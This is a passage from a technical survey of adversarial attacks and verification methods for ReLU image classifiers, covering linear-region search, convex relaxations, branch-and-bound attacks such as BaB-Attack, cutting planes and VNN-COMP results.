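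The averages also don't show how much the results vary between images. On the one-layer MNIST network with adversarial training, the region attack had the better average but did more than 5% worse than Carlini–Wagner on 79 of 1,000 images. After six more runs, each starting from the previous result, it beat Carlini–Wagner on 24 of those 79. Solving every visited region exactly therefore doesn't guarantee that the search has visited the best region.

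### Region search on large networks

The 2018 attack stored every inequality, which takes memory proportional to the number of neurons times the number of pixels. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, removed this limit with a solver that uses only products of the constraint matrix with vectors. It computes these products with forward and backward passes through the network, without building the list of inequalities.

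The attack also solves the dual problem, a maximisation whose value at any feasible point is a lower bound on the length of any adversarial perturbation in the region. Once this bound exceeds the length of the best perturbation found so far, the solver can abandon the region. The solver usually stops before reaching full accuracy, so the attack checks each candidate on the real network. These changes made the method about a thousand times faster and extended it to convolutional and residual networks, the largest with over 2.8 million neurons.

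The new version finds its starting points without relying on DeepFool. For each of several wrong classes, it takes the nearest training image that the network assigns to that class and searches for the decision boundary along the line from that image to the original. The attack therefore always begins with an adversarial example, though it may be far from the original.

The most striking result was on an MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training, which Croce and colleagues attacked with ℓ2 perturbations. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, the robust accuracy over 500 images was:

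| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Region attack | 3.2% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 53.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 91.8% |

An evaluator who ran only the last three attacks would have concluded that the network resisted perturbations of this size on at least half of the images. The gap was much smaller on the largest CIFAR-10 networks, where the region attack and PGD with 1,000 restarts differed by no more than three percentage points at every budget, though this test used only 100 images.

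The region attack was also slow. For 500 images on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it took 150 hours on one GPU, or 18 minutes per image. Carlini–Wagner took 55 hours, PGD with 10,000 restarts took 18 hours for each budget, and DeepFool took less than a minute.

FAB later achieved better results without solving a program inside each region. In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison for the ℓ2 norm, FAB reduced average robust accuracy to 35.57%, while the scaled-up region attack reduced it to 36.97%. They could not run the region attack on Restricted ImageNet because it required too much computation. Both attacks use the same linear function at any given point in a ReLU network. However, the region attack must stop at the region's edge and use sampling to reach the next one, while FAB can cross many regions in one step and then update its linear model at the new point.

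## Linear programming relaxations and the inputs they return

A linear programming relaxation covers every input within the budget in a single program, unlike DeepFool, FAB and the region attack. Its solution includes an input that the attacker can try on the real network.

### From neuron bounds to a candidate image

The attack runs as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every neuron's input, valid for the whole budget.
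2. Replace every ReLU whose state these bounds leave undecided with three linear inequalities.
3. For each wrong class j, maximise f_j − f_y over the relaxed network, or solve the dual problem.
4. Keep the pixel values from the solution and discard its neuron values.
5. Run these pixels through the real network. If g is above zero, they form an adversarial example.
6. If g is zero or below, start PGD from this input.

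For a first-layer neuron with input t = w · x + b, the bounds in step 1 are simple. If pixel i can range from αᵢ to βᵢ, the smallest t puts every pixel with a positive weight at αᵢ and every pixel with a negative weight at βᵢ:

l = b + Σ max(wᵢ, 0) αᵢ + Σ min(wᵢ, 0) βᵢ.

Swapping α and β gives u. Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation for later layers and lets each neuron's output vary independently within its interval. This takes little compute, but it ignores that all the neurons respond to the same pixels. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) gives an example with a random network that has four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The true range of the network's first output was 1.81 to 1.85, but interval bound propagation gave −11.68 to 13.47. The paper's linear relaxation stayed close to the true range.

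A tighter method solves the relaxation once for each bound, with the neuron's input as the objective, and works from the first layer to the last. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison in which this method took 34 to 1,523 times as long as a closed-form bound. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes a compromise that traces linear bounds back through a chosen number of layers and keeps the tighter of the traced and interval bounds.

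If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and v = t. If u is at most 0, it is always off and v = 0. Both equations are linear, so these neurons need no relaxation. For an undecided neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, the relaxation uses

- v ≥ 0,
- v ≥ t,
- v ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU graph between l and u forms the two lower sides, and the upper side joins the graph's end points. No smaller convex set contains this part of the graph. The triangle overestimates the neuron's output most at t = 0, by up to −ul/(u − l).

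### Wong and Kolter's dual

The linear program has a variable for every neuron, and the attacker has to solve it for every wrong class. Wong and Kolter considered this impractical with a standard solver and worked with the dual problem instead. Every feasible point of the dual gives a bound on the program's optimum, so they could choose a good feasible point instead of solving the dual exactly.

Their guess takes one backward pass. It starts with the objective f_j − f_y, which has a coefficient of +1 on class j and −1 on class y, and carries the coefficients back to the pixels much as backpropagation does:

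- A linear layer multiplies the coefficients by its transposed weight matrix.
- A neuron that is always on passes its coefficient a unchanged, and one that is always off sets it to 0.
- An undecided neuron with a positive coefficient uses the triangle's upper side, so a becomes a·u/(u − l), and the bound's constant grows by −a·ul/(u − l).
- An undecided neuron with a negative coefficient uses a line below the ReLU, v ≥ αt with α between 0 and 1, so a becomes αa.

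The pass ends with a linear function that lies above the real one everywhere within the budget:

f_j(x) − f_y(x) ≤ w · x + b₀.

Wong and Kolter minimise the correct class's lead, so their signs are the reverse of these. For an ℓ∞ budget, ignoring the pixel box, the right-hand side is largest at

x = x⁰ + ε · sign(w),

where it equals w · x⁰ + b₀ + ε‖w‖₁. This x is the candidate image. For other norms, the closed-form steps for a linearisation apply, with w in place of the gradient. With the pixel box, each pixel moves to the top of its allowed interval if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

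Any choice of α gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the linear program's optimal value. With that choice, the program's solution must agree with sign(w) at every pixel whose coefficient in w isn't zero. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) instead of searching for the best value. The resulting candidate still maximises their linear bound, but it may differ from the linear program's solution.

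With this α, the candidate is an FGSM step on a modified network. FGSM gives each neuron a slope of 0 or 1, but the dual gives an undecided neuron the slope u/(u − l), which depends on its range over the whole budget. So a neuron that is off at the original image but could turn on still affects the step's direction.

The single backward pass requires the neuron bounds to be known already. Computing them with the same method takes one pass for every pixel and one for every undecided neuron. Wong and Kolter call this computation the worst-scaling part of their approach.

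### A loose bound with an optimal input

In the two-neuron network, both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2. The triangle's upper side is v ≤ t/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities, with t₁ = x₁ + x₂ and t₂ = x₁ − x₂, gives

v₁ + v₂ ≤ x₁ + 2.

The relaxation therefore gives a maximum ReLU sum of 3, reached at x₁ = 1 for any x₂. The true maximum is 2, but the real network reaches it at the same inputs, so the input from this spurious solution is still the best possible attack. If the correct class leads by c = 1.5 at the centre, the relaxation gives g = 1.5 and the real network gives g = 0.5, which is enough to change the label.

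The dual finds this input in one step from the centre, where FGSM and PGD get stuck. Both neurons start with a coefficient of 1 and have slope ½, so w = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (1, 0), and the candidate is (1, 0).

An attacker can tolerate a large error in the bound as long as the relaxation peaks where the true function does. Here the relaxation's error is 2 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|), which is smallest on the edges of the square, where the true maximum also lies.

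### A promising input that fails

A different pair of neurons on the same square produces the opposite result:

g(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(3x₂) − 3.5.

The neuron inputs range from −4 to 4 and from −3 to 3, so the relaxation's upper bound on the ReLU sum is x₁ + x₂/2 + 3.5. It has a single maximum, at (1, 1):

| Input | Relaxed ReLU sum | Real ReLU sum | Real g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | −0.5 |
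| (1, −1) | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The relaxation has a higher value at (1, 1) than at (1, −1) because it overestimates the first neuron's output at (1, 1) as 2, when the real output is 0. It makes no error at (1, −1). The attack therefore returns (1, 1), a harmless image, even though an adversarial example exists.

Continuing with PGD doesn't help in this case, because the computed gradient at (1, 1) points out of the square and PGD stays where it is. From a uniformly random start, PGD with small steps reaches (1, −1) three times in eight. The relaxation's input should therefore be used in addition to random starting points.

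Two early papers combined bounds with PGD in this way. The attack in *MixTrain* (2018) takes several steps using the slope of a linear bound over a region around the current point, then starts PGD from the area it reaches. It adjusts the region's size as it runs, because the bound's error can send the search in the wrong direction if the region is too large, and the bound gives little information about the surroundings if the region is too small. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) compared the combined attack with PGD on two images, using 100,000 random starts. Only the combined attack found adversarial examples, but the images were already known to give this result, so the test shows that such images exist and not how common they are.

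### When the relaxed solution is feasible for the real network

A relaxed solution matches a real computation of the network if every undecided neuron's pair (t, v) lies on the ReLU graph. The lower sides of the triangle are part of this graph, but the upper side touches it only at the two ends, so a neuron on the upper side meets this condition only if its input is exactly l or u. When all the neurons meet the condition, the real network gives the returned image the same score as the relaxation. No input within the budget can exceed that score, so the image is the strongest possible attack.

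Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for the looser relaxation that Wong and Kolter's choice of α produces, which bounds each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. The lower line touches the ReLU graph only at zero, so a neuron on that line must have an input of exactly 0 to match the ReLU.

The condition always holds if no neuron is undecided, because the network is then linear over the whole budget. It can also hold when every neuron is undecided. *E-Globe* (2026) uses a small example network that, with its sign reversed, asks for the maximum of

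2 ReLU(0.5 − x) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 0.1

for x between −1 and 1. Both neurons can be on or off in this range. The triangle relaxation returns x = −1, where the first neuron's input is at its upper end and the second neuron's output is 0 on the triangle's lower side. The promised and real values are both 2.9.

The original two-neuron network can't meet the condition. Both neurons lie on their upper sides, so each input would have to be 2 or −2, and the two could only sum to −4, 0 or 4. But t₁ + t₂ = 2x₁, which is 2 at the relaxation's optimum. The relaxation doesn't capture this conflict because it bounds each neuron separately.

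One forward pass gives the difference between the score predicted by the linear program and the real score, so an evaluator doesn't have to check every neuron. If the difference is zero, the attack is optimal. If it is positive, the attack may still be optimal, as in the two-neuron network.

The relaxation can be less accurate for a neuron with a narrow input range than for one with a wide range. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron whose input can range from −2 to 18 with one whose input can range from −4 to 4. If the linear program's solution puts their inputs at 8 and 0, the relaxation overestimates the first neuron's output by 1 and the second's by 2. The paper's verifier uses these errors to choose which neuron to split into on and off cases.

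Developers can also train a network to make the difference small. During training, Zhu and colleagues penalised both the difference and the distance between each undecided neuron's input and the values that the condition requires. On a small convolutional MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, this lowered the certified upper bound on the error rate from 4.47% to 3.65% and the error rate under PGD from 2.4% to 2.2%.

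### The convex relaxation barrier

The relaxation's looseness depends heavily on how the network was trained. Wong and Kolter tested two copies of a convolutional MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. For the copy with standard training, PGD raised the error rate to 81.68% and the dual's upper bound was 100%, so the bound certified nothing. They trained the other copy to minimise the dual bound, which left it with few undecided neurons. PGD raised that copy's error rate to 4.11%, and the bound was 5.82%.

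Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked whether solving the relaxation better would close such gaps. They studied layer-wise relaxations, which relax each activation function separately; the best one for ReLU is the triangle. They proved that the Lagrangian dual of the original non-convex problem gives the same bound as the best layer-wise relaxation, so switching to the dual can't give a tighter one.

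To measure the limit, they solved a linear program for every neuron bound as well as for the final objective. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows robust error, the share of test images that the network either misclassifies to begin with or misclassifies after some perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. All the networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classify MNIST digits. PGD gives a lower bound, and the two relaxations give upper bounds:

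| Training | ε | PGD | Exact solver | Best layer-wise program | Wong and Kolter's dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

Results are given as ranges where the exact solver left some images undecided within its one-hour limit. On the first two networks, solving every linear program exactly improved the dual's bound by about ten percentage points but still left it more than 45 points above PGD. Salman and colleagues call this limit on the bound's tightness the convex relaxation barrier.

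The last two rows are more encouraging for relaxations. At ε = 0.3, the best program overestimated the true robust error by 0.32 points, while PGD underestimated it by 2.56. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore came from adversarial examples that PGD missed. The exact solver also beat PGD on an adversarially trained network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, where it found a robust error of at least 14.36% and PGD found 11.51%.

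Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest perturbation that PGD found with the certified lower bound, using ten images from each dataset. The perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the bound on MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times as large on CIFAR-10. These experiments did not test the inputs that the linear programs return, so they don't show how well those inputs would work as attacks.

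Relaxations outside this framework can get past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but with tighter inequalities than the triangle's. These can use the separate values that feed into a neuron as well as their weighted sum t. In the two-neuron network, x₁ and x₂ are at most 1, so

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

Adding these gives exactly 2, the true maximum. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes multi-neuron relaxations, which instead relax several neurons of a layer together. Semidefinite relaxations are also outside the framework.

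### Larger programs and faster solvers

Recent verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs) and often don't solve the full linear program. Li and colleagues read a candidate input off the signs of the linear bound's coefficients, which the verifier has already computed. This takes almost no extra computation, and one forward pass shows whether the candidate is an adversarial example. They also considered two alternatives. Exact linear programming gives the relaxation's true optimum, but its solvers usually run on the CPU and would delay a verifier that processes thousands of subproblems in parallel on a GPU. PGD is fast, but when it fails it doesn't show where the relaxation went wrong.

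Exact programs can still be worth the computation they require. *Fit-LRP* (2026) optimises the final linear bound exactly on a CPU and can outperform the leading GPU verifiers on some unusually difficult problems. Those problems concern the safety of cyber-physical systems, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

General-purpose linear programming is also moving to GPUs. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) surveys solvers such as cuPDLP, which improve the primal and dual solutions together through many steps that each take little computation. An attacker can stop such a solver early because they will test the candidate on the real network anyway. A certificate requires more care because the dual solution must satisfy all of its constraints.

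Researchers have also extended Wong and Kolter's dual to tighter relaxations. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds constraints that link several neurons and gives each constraint a non-negative multiplier. The calculation still carries coefficients backward through the layers, and any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound.

*E-Globe* instead makes the program exact. It keeps v ≥ 0 and v ≥ t but replaces the triangle's upper side with the equation v(v − t) = 0, which forces v to equal either 0 or t. Every feasible solution then matches what the network computes, so none is spurious. But the program is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

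### Proving that a whole region is misclassified

A relaxation can also strengthen an attack that has already succeeded. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, look for a box of images around known adversarial examples in which the network assigns every image to the same wrong class. The relaxation now has to bound that class's lead from below. Their method, PARADE, works as follows for changes in pixel brightness:

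1. Run a standard attack many times and fit a box around the adversarial examples it finds.
2. Use a relaxation to compute a linear lower bound on the wrong class's lead inside the box.
3. If this bound is positive everywhere in the box, stop, because every image in it is an adversarial example.
4. Otherwise, solve a linear program that shrinks the box. It keeps the total width of the sides as large as possible while reducing the bound's worst shortfall to a chosen fraction of its current value.
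5. Return to step 2 with the smaller box.

Removing the entire shortfall at once would guarantee success but would often cut away more of the box than necessary, because the relaxation becomes more accurate as the box shrinks. A box that narrowly fails under the old bound may pass under the new one.

On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, PARADE found large misclassified regions in 193 of 194 cases. A simpler method that shrinks every side by the same amount succeeded in 141. On the largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 62,000 neurons, PARADE took around two minutes per region, and the median region contained about 10⁵⁷³ images.

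The region's 10⁵⁷³ images are a tiny fraction of the images that the attack's ℓ∞ budget of 0.008 allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so 10⁵⁷³ images correspond to an average of about 1.5 brightness levels per value. The budget allows about five levels per value, or roughly 10²¹⁴⁷ images in total.

The proof is still valuable because sampling can miss large gaps. For rotation, scaling and shearing on an MNIST network, Dimitrov and colleagues compared PARADE with a method that accepts a region if at least 90% of sampled images are misclassified. The sampling method produced 24 regions with an average misclassification rate of 95.5%. The researchers then sampled images from a small part of each region at the corner closest to the original image. In 14 regions, the network misclassified fewer than half of these images, and in nine of those it misclassified none. The 44 regions that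 PARADE proved for the same network and transformations can't contain such gaps.

The proved regions also produced stronger attacks on randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. Dimitrov and colleagues used the centre of each region as the attack and measured the radius around it within which the smoothed classifier kept the wrong label. On average, this radius was about two to six times as large as for the individual adversarial examples used to build the regions. The method depends on relaxations that remain accurate over the whole box, and it did not scale to ImageNet classifiers in these experiments.

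## Branch and bound search guided by relaxations

The linear programming relaxation is inexact only at neurons that could be either on or off. Branch and bound picks one of these neurons and splits the problem into two smaller ones, one with the neuron fixed on and the other with it fixed off. The relaxation is exact for that neuron in both. The search repeats this and uses the relaxation's bounds to discard subproblems that can't contain an adversarial example. With enough time, it finds either an adversarial example or a certificate that none exists for each image.

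### One on/off variable per neuron

The exact attack on a ReLU network is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, follow Tjeng and Tedrake in giving each undecided neuron a variable s that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron's input t lies between l and u, its output v must satisfy

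- v ≥ 0,
- v ≥ t,
- v ≤ u·s,
- v ≤ t − l(1 − s).

With s = 0, the first and third inequalities force v = 0, and the second then requires t ≤ 0. With s = 1, the second and fourth force v = t, and the first then requires t ≥ 0. Every solution therefore corresponds to a real computation of the network.

If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes linear. The two upper limits on v are equal when s = (t − l)/(u − l), which gives v its largest possible value, u(t − l)/(u − l). This is the upper side of the triangle from the previous section, so relaxing s gives the triangle relaxation.

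At the other extreme, fixing every s leaves a linear program over a single linear region, like the ones solved in Croce and Hein's region attack. Branch and bound fixes some of the variables and relaxes the rest, which gives an upper bound on g over all inputs that put the fixed neurons in the chosen states.

### The search tree

The search starts with no neuron fixed and treats each subproblem as follows:

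1. Solve the relaxation. If its bound on g is zero or below, discard the subproblem.
2. Otherwise, run the solution's input through the real network. If g is above zero, stop, because this input is an adversarial example.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

If no subproblems remain, the image is certified. To find the exact maximum of g instead, the search discards every subproblem whose bound is no higher than the best real score so far. Bunel and colleagues show that several earlier exact methods, including Reluplex, are forms of branch and bound.

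These are the bounds for the two-neuron network, g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − c:

| Neurons fixed | Bound on the ReLU sum | Input that reaches the bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | (1, x₂) for any x₂ |
| First on | 3 | (1, 1) |
| First off | 2 | (1, −1) |
| First on, second on | 2 | (1, x₂) for any x₂ |
| First on, second off | 2 | (1, 1) |

Fixing the first neuron as on doesn't lower the bound, because the relaxation still lets the second neuron output 1 at (1, 1), where its real output is 0. Fixing the second neuron too lowers the bound to the true maximum of 2.

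With c = 2.2, the relaxation alone gives g ≤ 0.8 and leaves the image undecided. Branch and bound discards the subproblem with the first neuron off, where g is at most −0.2, and splits the other one. Both resulting subproblems also have an upper bound of −0.2, so solving five linear programs certifies the image.

With c = 1.9, the leaf with both neurons on returns an adversarial example such as (1, 0), where g = 0.1. A search that tests the input from every relaxation would stop earlier, because the first relaxation returns an input with x₁ = 1.

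Branching helps the attack more in the previous section's other example, g(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(3x₂) − 3.5. There the relaxation returned the harmless input (1, 1), and PGD couldn't move away from it. If we split the first neuron, the subproblem with the neuron off has a bound of −0.5, so we can discard it. The other subproblem has a bound of 0.5 at (1, −1), where the real network gives the same score, so one split is enough to find the adversarial example.

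The bounds can also lead the search to the wrong subproblem first. If we split the second neuron first, the subproblem with the neuron on has a bound of 1.5 and the one with it off has a bound of 0.5, but only the second contains an adversarial example. This doesn't slow a verifier down if the image is robust, because it has to rule out every subproblem anyway. An attacker needs only one leaf that contains an adversarial example, so the order of the search matters much more.

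### BaB-Attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, designed BaB-Attack, which uses a search order suited to attackers. Verifiers typically split the subproblem with the worst bound next, which produces a wide, shallow tree, but adversarial examples often appear only after the search has fixed many neurons. BaB-Attack therefore goes deep quickly. It also uses inputs that an attack needing less computation has brought close to the decision boundary but not across it. The paper minimises the correct class's lead, so its signs are reversed here.

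1. **Collect near-misses.** Run PGD from many varied starting points and keep the inputs with the highest g, as long as their neurons have different on/off patterns.
2. **Search from the top.** Split on eight neurons at once, which gives 256 subproblems, and bound them all on a GPU. Discard those with bounds of zero or below, pick some of the rest at random with a preference for high bounds, and split each of these on eight more neurons. This is a beam search, since it continues from only a limited number of subproblems at each level.
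3. **Call an exact solver.** Well before every neuron is fixed, pass the most promising subproblems to a mixed-integer solver.
4. **Dive.** Make these subproblems smaller by also fixing neurons that have the same state in all the near-misses.
5. **Search around near-misses.** Meanwhile, take a good near-miss and fix the neurons to its states, except for those whose states vary among the near-misses. Let the solver find the best input that this allows.
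6. **Update the pool.** Add any better near-misses from steps 2 to 5 and continue until the attack succeeds or runs out of time.

The bounds for step 2 come from α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that also uses branch and bound. The preference for high bounds is mild. With the default setting, raising a subproblem's bound by 10 makes the search about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

Step 5 finds inputs that PGD can't easily reach. Zhang and colleagues found that restarting PGD from a near-miss didn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised it. The solver can change the states of many neurons at once, even if g doesn't rise along the way.

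Step 2 can exclude every adversarial example by dropping the wrong subproblem, and step 4 can do so by fixing a neuron to the wrong state. A failed run therefore doesn't certify the image. Beam search could cover the whole tree if it went back to the subproblems it had skipped, but this would usually take far too long.

### Results on hard instances

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that other methods had left undecided. For each of eight networks, they attacked all 10,000 test images with two versions of PGD, each using 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and with AutoAttack. They then tried to certify the surviving images with α,β-CROWN. This left only one hard instance across two networks with certified training and 3,200 across the other six.

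The baseline was Gurobi, a general-purpose solver, applied to the full mixed-integer program. Both attacks had eight CPU cores and up to an hour per image, and BaB-Attack also used a GPU. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Times are averages in seconds:

| Network | Hard instances | Broken by Gurobi | Time | Broken by BaB-Attack | Time | Fall in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
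| A (MNIST) | 47 | 20 | 66 | 20 | 36 | 0.20 |
| B (MNIST) | 616 | 20 | 2,210 | 32 | 167 | 0.32 |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 151 | 3 | 989 | 3 | 55 | 0.03 |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 265 | 1 | 867 | 1 | 96 | 0.01 |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 914 | 3 | 1,852 | 6 | 108 | 0.06 |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 1,207 | 9 | 938 | 26 | 66 | 0.26 |

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 images, or 2.75%, and Gurobi found them for 56. The last column gives BaB-Attack's successes as a share of the 10,000 test images. No network's robust accuracy fell by more than 0.32 percentage points.

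For most of these networks, an evaluator would learn little more about the true robust accuracy from BaB-Attack. On network F, α,β-CROWN certified 9.00% of the test images, and the standard attacks left a robust accuracy of 21.07%. BaB-Attack lowered this upper bound to 20.81%, still almost 12 points above the certified figure. It helped most on the small network A, where it found adversarial examples for 20 of the 47 undecided images.

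The times leave out images on which an attack ran out of time, so they understate how long a full evaluation takes. On networks B, E and F, where BaB-Attack broke more images than Gurobi, the times for the two attacks also cover different sets of images. On C and D, where both attacks broke the same number of images, BaB-Attack was 18 times as fast as Gurobi on C and 9 times as fast on D.

Other attacks did much worse on the same images. FAB, with 100 steps and 50 restarts, broke none of the 3,200. The best of six additional attacks, Square, broke seven, all on MNIST. Square changes square patches of the image at random and uses no gradients.

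Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Network A, 20 images | Network B, 616 images |
|---|---|---|
| Random search from the top | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and search around near-misses | 20 | 31 |
| All parts | 20 | 32 |

The relaxation's bounds doubled the number of successes on network A but added only two on the larger network B. Most of the gain on B came from searching around near-misses, which uses PGD for its starting points and an exact solver for the rest. The paper doesn't test this search without the guided beam search, so it is unclear how much of the result on B depends on the relaxation.

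Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that speed is one limitation of BaB-Attack. It can easily take a few minutes to explore a tree, while gradient-based attacks often finish in seconds, so they recommend it only for images on which faster attacks fail. They designed it for networks whose robustness has to be known precisely, not for vision models too large for verifiers. All six networks in the table have two convolutional layers and two or three fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues say the attack is now part of α,β-CROWN.

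### Cutting planes and the pool of hard instances

Better verifiers have since certified many more hard instances. One important technique is the cutting plane, an extra inequality that tightens the relaxation without excluding any adversarial example. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) derives such inequalities from subproblems the search has already discarded.

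Suppose the search has shown that no adversarial example exists when neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any adversarial example must then have at least one of them on, so

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

This inequality holds everywhere in the tree, but it often adds nothing in its original form. For example, it is automatically true in the part of the tree where neuron 1 is on. The method therefore tries to release some of the fixed neurons and checks whether the bound still rules out an adversarial example. If fixing neuron 3 as off is enough by itself, the inequality becomes s₃ = 1, which also helps where neuron 1 is on.

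The method also starts by growing several trees, each splitting on different neurons, and shares the inequalities between them. In the two-neuron example with c = 2.2, splitting on the first neuron in one tree shows that it must be on, and another tree does the same for the second neuron. Only the region with both neurons on remains, where g is at most −0.2.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method, BICCOS, on a collection of networks from which BaB-Attack's developers had also taken several of theirs. The table compares the certified share of images with the share that survived attack, using a limit of 200 seconds per image:

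| Network | Certified without cuts | Certified with BICCOS | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |

The certified share rose by 3.5 to 7 points on these networks, while BaB-Attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.32 points. With a simpler setting, BICCOS certified all 76.5% on the MNIST network and left no hard instances. Many images that neither attacks nor verifiers could settle in 2022 were probably robust, which would explain why a much stronger attack broke so few of them.

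Progress on larger networks has been slower. On 200 CIFAR-100 images chosen to be difficult, BICCOS raised the number of certified images from 119 to 125, while attacks found no adversarial example for 168. On 200 images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the number certified rose from 135 to 140, and attacks failed on 157.

### Verifiers as finders of counterexamples

A search order that helps prove robustness can hinder the search for adversarial examples. BICCOS explores the tree level by level because subproblems with few fixed neurons yield the most widely useful inequalities. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for perturbations that change only a few pixels, also works level by level so that it can bound many subproblems at once. According to the paper, this can delay the deep subproblems in which an exact solver might quickly find an adversarial example, and its experiments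 run separate attacks first.

Another approach is to reorder the verifier's search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara et al., 2025) ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain an adversarial example, using their depth in the tree and the relaxation's bound. In the paper's small example, two subproblems have bounds of 2.0 and 1.8. The paper's method, Oliva, splits the first and finds an adversarial example in one of its halves, without solving the halves of the second.

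One version of Oliva always takes the most promising subproblem. Another accepts less promising ones early in the search, in case the ranking is misleading. On 690 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains on images that had an adversarial example. When an image has none, Oliva still has to rule out every subproblem, so the order makes little difference.

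The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives a broader picture of how well verifiers find counterexamples. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition compared 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN came first and Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

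One entry, SuperSimple, served as a baseline. It runs PGD and then computes bounds without any branching, so its counterexamples show what PGD can find alone. These are the numbers of counterexamples on four image or synthetic benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
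| SoundnessBench | 60 | 45 | 39 | 0 |

On the three image benchmarks, the leading verifiers found at most four more counterexamples than PGD. By contrast, SoundnessBench's designers built in counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. That benchmark's result shows that verifiers can find such points, but not how often they occur in ordinary classifiers. The competition's totals also don't separate counterexamples that a verifier found in its search tree from those it found with an initial attack.

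The competition's vision transformer benchmark consists almost entirely of hard instances. Its designers removed CIFAR-10 images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and those that a simple bound could certify. No tool found an adversarial example for any of the remaining 200 problems. α,β-CROWN certified 123 of them, and another verifier, ACT, certified all 200. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so some of its certificates may be wrong, but the benchmark again suggests that most images that strong attacks fail to break are robust.

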